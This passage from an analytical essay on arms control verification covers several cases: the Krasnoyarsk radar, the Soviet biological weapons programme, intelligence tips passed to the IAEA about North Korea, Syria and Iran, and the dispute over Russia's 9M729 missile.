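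By then the public quarrel had made a concession more embarrassing. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission and the Soviets determined not to give one. In private, Shultz and Shevardnadze looked for a solution Moscow could tolerate. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* lists the possibilities they discussed, such as the Soviets building a space facility on the site, or dismantling the radar while making a statement that expressed satisfaction with the treaty. The private talks let the two men try out terms without committing themselves, while the public charge kept up the pressure.

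In a September 1989 letter to President George H. W. Bush, Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar. The following month Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed the ministers' paper two years earlier. Shevardnadze also argued that the Soviet Union now had the legal and moral right to demand answers about American radars in Greenland and England (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

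Podvig and Woolf write that the evidence was strong enough to convince the Soviet Union to admit the violation. The internal papers suggest a slightly different explanation: Soviet officials had known about the violation for years, but the evidence made their cover story hard to sustain. Meanwhile, American officials had reportedly warned them that the Senate was unlikely to approve START while the radar stood.

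### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory, which would have suggested a breach of the 1972 convention banning biological weapons. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States repeated its charge for years without persuading many independent scientists. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) called the evidence "largely discredited" and grouped the charge with the failed allegations about yellow rain. The spores had in fact come from a biological weapons plant, but the convention had no inspectors to establish this.

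In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. His institute belonged to Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that the Soviet government had set up in 1973 to hide work on biological weapons. British and American intelligence already had a good deal of information about the programme. But Kelly (2002) says in *The Trilateral Agreement* that the information was not credible enough to hold senior policymakers' attention until Pasechnik gave his account. Kelly, a British weapons inspector, took part in the visits that followed.

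Pasechnik was an unusual human source because he had already left the country. The Soviets could no longer arrest him, and they knew whom they had lost. Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), which is based on Kremlin papers, describes how Soviet officials began preparing for awkward questions before anyone had asked them. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation, and exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict Moscow's statements that it had never had biological weapons. Karpov, by then a deputy foreign minister, backed down the next day.

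Bush did not raise the subject when he met Gorbachev in Malta that December, six weeks after the defection. The British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, made the first formal approach on 14 May 1990, delivering a joint protest that said they had information that the Soviet Union had a large, secret biological weapons programme. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a letter about the programme. Hoffman describes the letter as highly selective, and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to foreigners. It isn't clear how much Gorbachev had known before.

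Three days after the protest, the US Secretary of State, James Baker, rode with Shevardnadze to a monastery outside Moscow, with only their interpreters in the car. Baker gave him a short paper outlining what the United States knew, and Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would check. Bush raised the matter with Gorbachev at Camp David in June, and Baker supplied another paper in July. At the end of July, officials met in Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's reply, which he was to give Baker in August and which said, "We have no biological weapons."

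The British and Americans kept all this from the public. They gave Soviet leaders a conclusion and an outline of their information, and later the names of the institutes they wanted to see, but they did not publish Pasechnik's account. There was no point in hiding his identity from Moscow, but it was still worth concealing how much he had told them and what they knew from other sources. The teams that made the later visits reported only to London and Washington, and their reports were still secret when Kelly wrote, eight years after the last visit.

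### The visits and the trilateral agreement

Gorbachev responded to the pressure in 1990 by inviting the two governments to visit Biopreparat. In January 1991 their experts went to four institutes, all of which Pasechnik had known well. The two sides first had to agree on which sites the visitors would see, for how long and on what terms, and Kelly says the Soviets used the delay to clean up and prepare cover stories. The accusers could not lose Pasechnik by being specific, but they did tell the Soviets which buildings to prepare.

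At Obolensk, the hosts cited quarantine as the reason to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts claimed milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors did not believe these explanations and left more suspicious than they had arrived. But almost everything they saw could also have had a peaceful use, so the visits produced no single piece of conclusive evidence.

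Moscow then demanded visits in return, and a Soviet team toured four American sites in December 1991. The team saw the decaying remains of the programme the United States had ended in 1969 and claimed they were a capability in storage. One member was Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat, who later moved to the United States and called himself Ken Alibek. He confirmed that his side had deceived the visitors in January. His book *Biohazard* describes a network of more than forty sites, so the January visitors had seen only a small part of it.

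In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. That August, information from another defector prompted a further joint protest, and in September the three governments issued a statement, known as the Trilateral Agreement, noting that Russia had ended offensive research and closed its test facilities. Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided commercial secrets were protected. The parties also planned working groups on subjects such as converting the old laboratories and exchanging accounts of past programmes.

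The agreement had no standing body with settled rules, and the parties spent much of their time negotiating procedure. Each round of visits covered four sites. Two of the Russian plants shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, for example, and the Russians would let the visitors see those only if they gave up another visit. The visitors nonetheless found aerosol test chambers, large production lines in hardened buildings, and space for filling weapons. In return, Russian teams inspected three sites in the United States and one in Britain in early 1994. The drug company Pfizer, which owned two of them, was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in.

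The accusers therefore ended up defending private companies against inspection. Kelly says the industry's anger contributed to the United States' decision in 2001 to reject a plan to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention.

The talks broke down over military sites and Russia's past weapons work. In April 1994 the British and Americans gave confidential accounts of their own former weapons programmes, but Russia offered nothing in return. Russia made a presentation that October, which the other two governments found inadequate. Senior diplomats met again in 1995 but made little progress. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the US Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, who did not reply. Kelly attributes the failure of the talks to a lack of collective resolve.

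Kelly thinks the trilateral process encouraged Yeltsin's admission. By then Russia had also dismantled some equipment at Obolensk and put some other Biopreparat plants to new uses, although the collapse of the Russian economy may explain part of this. The visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the places they covered. But Russia never opened its military laboratories or gave a full history of the programme. In 2002 many of the directors who had run the illicit work were still in charge, and Western analysts disagreed on whether the programme was active, dormant or beyond revival.

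### Why the outcomes differed

In both cases, senior Soviet leaders knew enough to recognise that the official story was false, and Shevardnadze delivered it both times. Ignorance at the top therefore doesn't explain why the radar case ended with an admission and the radar's demolition, while the biological weapons case ended with an unanswered letter. Gorbachev may be a partial exception. The protest of May 1990 forced his officials to tell him something about the biological programme. This is an advantage of raising a suspicion with a country's leader, since an honest one might act on it. But the account Gorbachev received was misleading, and the denials continued.

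The sensitivity of the source mattered less than whether the accusers could prove what they knew. They could reveal satellite photographs of the radar with little harm, and Pasechnik, who was safe in Britain, was far less exposed than a source still working in a laboratory. Anyone with a map could see that Krasnoyarsk was not on the Soviet border. Pasechnik could tell the visitors what a test chamber was for, but they could not prove it to somebody who preferred the Soviet explanation.

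The radar accusation was also more specific. It concerned one building and one clause, and both sides understood what was at issue even while they disagreed about the radar's purpose. The biological charge began with a whole secret programme and narrowed to a few institutes. The charge was precise enough for Moscow to know what the accusers meant, but the convention permitted peaceful and defensive research, so the two sides argued anew about the purpose of each chamber and fermenter. Naming particular sites helped the Soviets prepare those sites but did not oblige them to explain the rest of the programme.

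Washington had more leverage over the radar, since it could hold back a treaty that Gorbachev wanted. It kept up its demand for six years and refused every partial offer. Over biological weapons, the British and Americans were pressing a government that was losing control of its country, and then a successor they wanted to support. They had other business with Moscow that seemed more likely to succeed, and Kelly says that keeping up political attention was their biggest challenge. The radar's removal was also easier to verify, because a satellite could confirm it, while even a sincere Russian government would have had to open its military laboratories to show that the weapons work had stopped. Since the radar was the easier case in nearly every respect, these two cases can't show which difference was decisive.

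## Passing intelligence to an international inspectorate

The British and Americans had no inspectorate to which they could take Vladimir Pasechnik's account of the Soviet biological weapons programme. A government with a similar source on a nuclear programme can go to the IAEA. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to build them. Each must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check the declaration. If another government tells the agency that something is missing from a declaration, the inspectors have a reason to look for it.

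### How an inspectorate uses a tip

Carnegie and Carson divide the process into three stages. An intelligence officer might first brief a few senior officials of the inspectorate, who lock any papers in a safe. The inspectorate's analysts then compare the tip with what they already have, such as the accused's declarations, earlier inspection results and material from other governments. If the tip seems sound, the inspectorate can question the accused in its own name and ask for a visit. Finally, it reports its conclusions to its member states without the details it received in confidence.

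A tip can lead inspectors to evidence that they can cite instead of the tip. In the invented example of the secret weapons site, the accuser could tell inspectors which building to visit. If they found traces of undeclared nuclear material there, they could report the traces to everyone without mentioning the source.

The accused country can still see where the inspectors go. If they drive past forty buildings and stop at the forty-first, its counter-intelligence service will start listing possible sources, as it would after a private accusation. But inspectors also ask many questions that aren't based on intelligence, because countries often make mistakes in their declarations, so the accused country can't be sure which kind of question it is facing.

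Showing evidence only to close allies often leaves out the governments an accuser needs to persuade. Carnegie and Carson give the example of the IAEA's Board of Governors, whose member states decide whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but still need the votes of Ghana and Estonia. The inspectorate's analysts can examine the intelligence on behalf of governments that will never see it.

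Passing intelligence to an inspectorate works only if the accuser trusts it to keep secrets. Carnegie and Carson describe the usual precautions, such as classification levels, short lists of authorised readers and penalties for leaking. One official told them about a separate computer system for sensitive technical material. Another admitted that members of his organisation expected a few states known for cyber-espionage to get into some of its systems. Such systems still keep out most governments, but they may not keep out the accused if it is one of those few states.

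The inspectorate also needs analysts who can tell a good tip from a bad one. The IAEA has hired specialists in satellite imagery, for example, but they may have to work with poor images. Hibbs (2012) writes in *Intel Inside* that a government will degrade its photographs before handing them over, which makes them harder to authenticate. By contrast, if the agency doubts something in a public database, it can ask the people who run it.

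Other governments need to trust that the inspectorate isn't working for the donor. Carnegie and Carson think it can build that trust by confirming tips from several sources and rejecting faulty ones. An inspectorate with its own spies would depend less on donors, but few governments would agree to create one, since it could spy on them too.

### Does better protection bring in more intelligence?

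In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help them organise international pressure, but they withheld the information. Carnegie and Carson predict that governments will share more of this kind of intelligence, particularly about their rivals, once an inspectorate gets better at protecting it. Would-be violators should then be more afraid of being caught.

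They tested the argument in their 2019 article and in *Nuclear Proliferation*, a chapter of their 2020 book. They collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and examined every country they counted as a nuclear proliferation case, including North Korea and Iran but also American partners such as South Korea and Taiwan. They compared the periods before and after the IAEA strengthened its protection of intelligence, and concluded that the change led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

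The timing makes the cause hard to isolate. Carnegie and Carson think the end of the Cold War made the IAEA's reforms politically possible, but it also changed much else. Inspectors also discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had hidden a huge nuclear weapons programme from them, which gave governments a new reason to share what they knew. When Carnegie and Carson consider the end of the Cold War as an alternative explanation, they distinguish American allies from other countries. A general improvement in relations might have increased sharing about all countries, whereas their theory predicts an increase mainly for countries that Washington wanted to expose. But Washington may have become more worried about those countries at the same time.

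Researchers can count only the disclosures that have come to light, and the best-protected ones are the least likely to do so, so the rise in sharing could be larger than the counts show. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret, since governments may have built fewer of them or hidden them better.

Carnegie and Carson found a similar pattern at the tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, which needed intelligence to connect senior commanders with atrocities. Governments had reason to be cautious, because after Germany released drone photographs, Serbian leaders sent people back to the mass graves to remove and scatter the evidence. Carnegie and Carson report that the United States shared important intelligence once the tribunal had rules to protect it, and that this helped prosecutors indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević in 1999. However, NATO was at war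 with his government at the time, so Washington also had a stronger motive to help.

Better protection for shared intelligence can also skew inspections, because donors choose what to share and the inspectorate usually can't tell what they have kept back. Carnegie and Carson expect governments to report on their rivals but not their friends, which gives the best-informed governments a subtle influence over whom the inspectorate investigates. Even if the inspectorate judges every tip fairly, it may spend most of its time on the donors' rivals.

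### North Korea's missing waste

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. The following month, North Korea declared its nuclear material, including a little plutonium, one of the two materials used in nuclear bombs. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, puts the amount at less than 100 grams. North Korea said it had extracted the plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990, at a large unfinished plant in Yongbyon.

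Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from its extraction, and wiped surfaces in the plant for traces. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American government laboratory PNNL, a former inspector recalls that the North Koreans readily agreed to this. The agency's techniques had improved very quickly through its work in Iraq, and the North Koreans did not know how much it could learn from wiping a surface. Like an intelligence agency, the inspectors had a method that worked best on people who didn't understand it.

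The results suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then head of the agency, told the UN Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like two gloves that did not match, so there had to be another two somewhere. The samples couldn't show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

It made sense to look for the waste, because a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Another government had told the agency about sites at Yongbyon that might hold waste. Blix did not name the government, but Fischer identifies the United States as the source of the satellite images.

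In September 1992 the North Koreans let two IAEA officials briefly visit two sites. One had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other held military equipment in what the hosts described as a one-storey building. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower storey, apparently designed for nuclear waste, which landscaping had since hidden. Pictures from that autumn showed another site being covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs, and the road to it erased. The agency's staff recognised the layout from a similar waste site outside Baghdad.

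Blix first tried to arrange a visit without making a formal demand. At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November, he asked North Korea's atomic energy minister to let the agency see the hidden storey and the buried site and take samples. He relied on an earlier invitation to visit any site, declared or not, because he thought this would be easier for the North Koreans to accept. The minister didn't refuse, but his later messages brought no agreement.

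On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which the safeguards agreement allows when the agency considers a country's information and explanations inadequate. He named the two sites and attached a list of the inconsistencies. The IAEA had never requested a special inspection of an undeclared site before.

The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes North Korea's objections in January, when a team of senior officials pressed for the visits. The North Koreans said the sites were military and the agency was using information from a third party. The team answered that the agency's own samples and information from North Korea itself had cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. This was a good answer because North Korea could not blame American intelligence for the inconsistencies,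 which had begun to emerge in July 1992. If the case had rested on the photographs alone, the agency would have been repeating one government's accusation against another.

The Board of Governors met in closed session later in February and looked at the satellite pictures. Commercial satellites did not yet offer such images, and intelligence agencies controlled the ones the Board saw. By allowing the IAEA to show them, the United States accepted that they would be seen by governments it would not normally trust with such material. It could take that risk with photographs, but a report from an engineer inside the plant would have been much harder to put before the Board, even in closed session. The governors endorsed Blix's request without a vote.

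But the inspectors could not get in. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it soon accused IAEA officials of joining a hostile country's plot. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the matter to the Security Council. The Council only invited North Korea to comply, and China and Pakistan abstained.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, but in May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor so haphazardly that inspectors could no longer work out how it had used the reactor. A deal with the United States that October froze the nuclear programme and put off access to the two suspect sites for at least five years. Fischer says Washington had in effect accepted uncertainty about how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, provided it separated no more.

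Fischer considers the satellite images a useful precedent for giving national intelligence to the IAEA, but notes how confrontational the special inspection procedure proved. The United States convinced the Board with the agency's help, which it might not have managed alone, but neither the United States nor the agency could make North Korea open the building.

### A tip that came too late

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria. The IAEA asked for information as soon as the attack became public, according to Trend, a news outlet in Azerbaijan. The United States supplied some on 24 April 2008, more than seven months after the bombing, and said the building had been a nuclear reactor that was not yet operating and contained no nuclear material.

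Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, pointed out in *Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* (2008) that Syria was obliged to report a nuclear facility while still planning it, and he deplored the delay in telling the agency. UN News' *UN nuclear agency to probe claim on Syrian installation bombed by Israel* quotes his complaint that Israel's use of force undermined "the due process of verification". UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief dispatches team to Syria* (2008) reports that he repeated the criticism in June when he announced that a team would go to Syria.

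If the inspectors had been tipped off earlier, they could have asked to see the building while it stood. Syria would have had to let them in or explain why not, and a refusal would have been informative. By the time they arrived, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building on the site. The IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

A government considering an air strike has clear reasons to keep quiet. Once inspectors asked about the building, Syria would know that somebody had found it, and could defend it or spend months arguing about access, as North Korea had done. Bombing a reactor also becomes more dangerous once it contains fuel. Carnegie and Carson's solution reduces the risk that sharing intelligence will expose its source, but it does much less for a government mainly worried about losing time or surprise.

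### Forgeries, leaks and spying

A donor may pass on false information, knowingly or not. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the IAEA received documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger, and found that they were forged. Hibbs writes that ElBaradei rejected the intelligence that Iraq had restarted secret nuclear work, and that this was partly why he and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2005. The agency had shown its independence from its most powerful donor, the United States, which invaded Iraq anyway.

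Selective tips are harder to deal with, because each may be accurate. Ynetnews' *IAEA head slams US for holding back info on Syrian reactor* reports that by 2008 the agency was using intelligence from the United States and other Board members to investigate Iran. In 2011 ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, relied partly on such intelligence when he suggested that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. Iran was demanding to see the documents behind the charges, and said Western countries wanted a way into the national security affairs of weaker states. Russia objected too. The IAEA used many sources to look for undeclared activity and called this approach "information-driven safeguards", but Russian diplomats began calling it "intelligence-driven".

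Russia's objection had some merit. The agency was moving towards separate inspection plans for each country, which the countries could not negotiate. If intelligence from a few governments helped shape those plans, those governments could influence routine inspections as well as investigations of particular suspicions. Hibbs nevertheless thinks the agency had sound reasons for the change. Several countries had hidden nuclear work from inspectors who were concentrating on declared sites, and member states would not pay for many more inspections.

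Leaks can come from the donor's side as well as from the inspectorate. In late 2012 officials from a country critical of Iran gave the Associated Press a document with calculations of the explosive yield of a nuclear weapon. Hibbs believes that the IAEA had probably already seen it and debated whether it was genuine, but Amano declined to say whether the agency knew of it. In Vienna people speculated that Israeli or Western officials had leaked it to obstruct negotiations with Iran. Outsiders knew too little about the document for it to prove much, but the leak gave critics an example of what they feared.

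Carnegie and Carson found that leaks were rare in the organisations they studied. They attribute this partly to governments usually giving sensitive material to a few chosen officials, often in a small technical body that is easier to secure than the UN headquarters. Some of their evidence comes from interviews with staff of such organisations, who have an interest in appearing trustworthy. Still, governments with a lot to lose have continued to share intelligence with these organisations.

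The most damaging allegation is that inspectors are spying. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in 1991 to disarm Iraq, depended on experts and equipment that governments lent it. For years Iraq accused UNSCOM of working for American intelligence. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence services had used its operations as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without its knowledge. At the end of that year the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its own staff. Blix, who led the new body, insisted that intelligence should flow only one way, from governments to inspectors.

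That rule protects an honest inspectorate, but an accused government cannot easily check that inspectors follow it. Iranian officials voiced the same suspicion in 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The officials accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of preparing the ground for the attack, and later that month Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the inspectors.

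Acton argues that arms control agreements cannot be verified effectively unless intelligence agencies share information with inspectorates, though he acknowledges that sharing is risky for both. Most agreements allow it, and he observed in 2014 that it seemed to be growing more common, especially in the investigation of Iran. The North Korean case supports his argument. Inspectors learned from their samples that waste was missing, but they needed satellite pictures to identify likely hiding places. The pictures alone could not establish what was inside. Acton thinks governments can make sharing less controversial. Hibbs advised the IAEA to explain its methods to its members, many of which had lost track of how it was using other countries' information.

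## Should the accused demand specific evidence first?

An accused government often replies that it will discuss the matter once it has seen the evidence. Iran said this to the IAEA, Russia said it to the United States about a cruise missile, and China has had to decide whether to say it about American charges that it tests nuclear weapons and that its companies copy American AI models. The reply is reasonable from an innocent government that doesn't understand the accusation, but it can also help a guilty one learn how the accuser found out.

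### The case for asking first

No government can disprove a vague charge. An innocent one could open thirty buildings at the site in the invented example and still be accused of leaving out the right one. Vague charges also take the accuser very little effort, so a government that answers them all may get more of them. In the 1970s, the Americans found that frivolous Soviet complaints could take up a lot of time, even though those complaints named the silos.

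Answering an accusation can also mean giving up secrets that have nothing to do with a violation. To show that a missile is legal, a government may have to reveal how much fuel the missile holds and when it was tested. The War Zone's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* reports that Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, complained that Washington had asked for the time and place of every test of missiles in the relevant category so that it could pick out the "dubious" ones itself. Washington may instead have asked about every test to hide which launch interested it. But Russia could not tell whether Washington was protecting a source or had no particular launch in mind.

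The accuser may also be wrong, as the United States was about Iraq. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to declare its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages and said it had no such weapons, and American officials treated the gaps in the declaration as more evidence of guilt. When Colin Powell addressed the Council in February 2003, he described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. His main source was an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence had not let the CIA question the man directly, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made the laboratories up. Iraq had no laboratories to show and could not challenge a witness whose name it did not know. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile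 in 1991.

Specific evidence helped expose the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late November 2002, and intelligence agencies suggested sites to inspect. Hans Blix, the head inspector, later said that they had found something at only three of these sites, and no weapons of mass destruction at any. An accuser open to correction might have concluded that its sources were poor, but the United States invaded in March 2003. Iraq's experience is a strong argument for testing the evidence, though this did not protect Iraq from an accuser that discounted the results.

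### The case for answering first

An innocent diplomat and a counter-intelligence officer looking for a leak would ask for the same things, such as the date of the trial or a copy of the photograph. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* (2018), the US intelligence chief described Russian requests for more information as an attempt to learn how the United States had detected the missile, but he was guessing at the motive.

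A guilty government that has seen the evidence can also admit only what the accuser can prove and offer a harmless explanation for it. If it has to speak first, it risks denying something the accuser knows to be true. Police interviewers sometimes hold back evidence for this reason.

An innocent government can sometimes clear itself easily, as the Soviets did in the 1970s by explaining that their new silos were launch-control posts. It has more to lose by explaining if the innocent explanation is also a secret, for example if the building contains a lawful weapon that nobody abroad is supposed to know about.

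Much of this disagreement comes from confusing identification with proof. A government accused of testing a missile that flew too far needs only enough detail to tell which missile the accuser means. Unlike a judge, it can then check its own records, so it doesn't need the accuser to prove what happened. Proof matters more to third countries. It may also matter to a leader whose officials are misleading him, as Gorbachev's did over biological weapons.

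### The Russian cruise missile

The dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, shows how hard it can be to decide when the accuser has said enough. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles able to fly between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Countries could still test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from land, at any distance, if they used a fixed launcher reserved for tests. The treaty also defined a cruise missile's range as how far it could fly before its fuel ran out, so a ground-launched missile could violate the treaty without ever having flown 500 kilometres.

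The fullest American account, in the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2019), describes how Russia used the exception as cover. Russian engineers first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. They then flew it from a mobile launcher, but kept those flights under 500 kilometres. Each set of tests could pass as lawful. To make its case, Washington had to show that the same missile had flown in both, which probably took more sensitive intelligence than tracking a flight. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so inspectors could not check on site.

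Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, first raised the matter with Moscow in May 2013. Paula DeSutter, a former head of the department's verification work, later criticised the Obama administration for not raising it between 2010 and 2013, in testimony printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *INF Withdrawal and the Future of Arms Control* (2019). Moscow replied that it had investigated and considered the case closed, according to the Arms Control Association's early 2014 article *U.S. Raises INF Concerns With Russia*. Russia later complained that it did not know what the Americans were talking about, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier claim to have investigated.

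Outsiders did not know which missile the Americans meant. *The New York Times* revealed the private exchange in January 2014 without naming it. Some people suspected the RS-26, a ballistic missile, and others the R-500, an existing cruise missile. The Americans later said it was neither. Before the administration made its finding public, the Brookings commentary *Allegations of Russian Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Violations* had considered a similar charge from a congressman who gave no details, and had dismissed it as baseless.

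The United States formally accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in July 2014, but The Moscow Times noted that the official who announced this did not describe the violation. American and Russian experts met to discuss it that September. In December, Russia's foreign ministry said that Washington "stubbornly refuses to articulate its accusations", according to Sputnik's *Washington's Accusations of Violating INF Treaty Vague, Baseless* (2014). At about the same time, American officials testified to Congress that Russia had provided no information, had not acknowledged that the missile existed, and had instead accused the United States of violations, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Russian Arms Control Violation Prompts Joint Staff Assessment*.

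For years, the United States gave few public details to support its charge that Russia had violated the INF Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.: Russian INF Treaty Breach Persists* notes that the State Department's 2014, 2015 and 2016 reports all left out the type of missile, the number of tests and where they took place. James Acton argued in July 2015 that the charge was "not sticking" abroad because Russia could say there was no evidence and refuse to address it. Bradley (2015), in *Allies Know Russia Continues to Violate INF Treaty*, reports that Acton wanted Washington to release as much as it could without compromising its intelligence.

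In 2017 the State Department disclosed what kinds of information it had given Moscow and called that information "more than enough" to identify the missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). On 29 November that year Christopher Ford, a White House official, publicly named the missile as the 9M729, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Russia then acknowledged the missile but said its range was too short for the treaty to cover it. Ryabkov set out Russia's case at a briefing in November 2018, a month after President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty.

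### What Moscow had received

At that briefing Ryabkov said that before any serious investigation, the United States should have identified the missile, specified which launches broke the treaty, and provided objective data showing that the missile had flown too far. He considered the data the most important and said the Americans had never supplied it, according to TASS's *US provides no objective data on Russia’s alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018).

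| Subject | What Washington says it provided | What Moscow says it received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The missile | The names of the companies that made it and, later, the designation 9M729 | The missile's identity, but only after four years |
| The launcher | Russia's internal designation for the vehicle | A satellite picture of a vehicle that launched many kinds of missile |
| The tests | A test history with coordinates | An area where many missiles had flown, with the wrong dates and launchers |
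| The range | A statement that it was between 500 and 5,500 kilometres | No objective data |

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019) makes the complaint about the four years, which is consistent with the missile being publicly named in late 2017. The State Department gives the dates of its meetings with the Russians but not which facts it shared at each, so outsiders can't tell how much Moscow knew in 2014. The company and the launcher alone would not have identified the missile, because the design bureau, Novator, was also working on the R-500 and a similar naval missile, and the army's R-500 had flown from the same test range.

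But Russia's statements weaken its claim that it could not tell which missile was at issue. TASS's *Diplomat says Russia got no response from US over INF Treaty talks* quotes Ryabkov as saying that Russian experts had corrected the Americans about the duration of the 9M729 tests and the launchers used. Russia could correct these details only if it knew which missile the Americans meant. The corrections may have come after Washington named the missile, in which case they are little evidence of what Russia knew in the early years. But they show that by 2018 Russia knew enough to check its own records.

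Russia knew how far its missile had flown, so it did not need the range data as well unless other governments had to be convinced. A precise figure would have been useful to them, but it could also have shown Russian counter-intelligence what had tracked the flight. Still, Washington could have given more detail about the flights once it had decided to go public. At a briefing on 23 January 2019, a Russian general said that every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014, except intercontinental ones, had stayed within the treaty's limit. The State Department's report that August still gave no date or distance for any flight that would contradict him.

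Russia displayed the missile's launch container and launcher at the same event. The Moscow Times' *Russia, in Effort to Defuse U.S. Nuclear Dispute, Displays New Missile* reports the general's claim that the 9M729 could fly at most 480 kilometres, ten less than the missile it was based on. Only a month earlier, Ryabkov had said that showing the missile would set an undesirable precedent, according to Sputnik (2018). The United States and most of its allies stayed away. They were right that a display could not explain the earlier long flights, but they would have lost little by sending experts, and their absence let Russia say that it had been open and they hadn't.

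By then both governments seemed inclined to let the treaty collapse, according to Topychkanov, Kile and Davis in *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament*, their chapter of SIPRI's 2019 yearbook. The State Department says that Russian ministers had been suggesting ways to leave the treaty since 2004, and Russia says that the United States wanted to build missiles of its own. The United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

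Later evidence supports the American charge. The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*, a Reuters report from 2026, describes missile fragments stamped "9M729" that were found in western Ukraine. Two sets of outside experts thought they were genuine. Ukrainian prosecutors say one of the missiles flew more than 1,200 kilometres in October 2025. Ukraine is at war with Russia and so is not a neutral source, and Russia could have altered the design after 2019, but a distance more than twice the maximum Russia claimed makes its account very hard to believe.

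Russia therefore seems to have been guilty and to have used the demand for evidence effectively. The demand worked for years because the accuser was withholding a lot, and an innocent Russia could have said almost the same things until about 2017.

### Iran's "alleged studies"

In July 2005 American officials showed senior IAEA staff in Vienna documents that they said came from a stolen Iranian laptop. The documents ran to more than a thousand pages and described a project to make a uranium compound known as green salt, tests of high explosives, and changes to the nose of the Shahab-3 missile that looked suitable for a nuclear warhead. The IAEA called these the "alleged studies".

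In August 2007 Iran and the agency agreed on a plan for settling all open questions about Iran's nuclear past. Iran called the alleged studies baseless and politically motivated, but promised to give the agency its assessment once it had received the documents. The agency promised Iran access to the documents it held. However, the agency reported in May 2008 that it had seen some of the most important documents but did not possess them, and so could not show them to Iran. ElBaradei asked the governments that had supplied the material to let him share copies.

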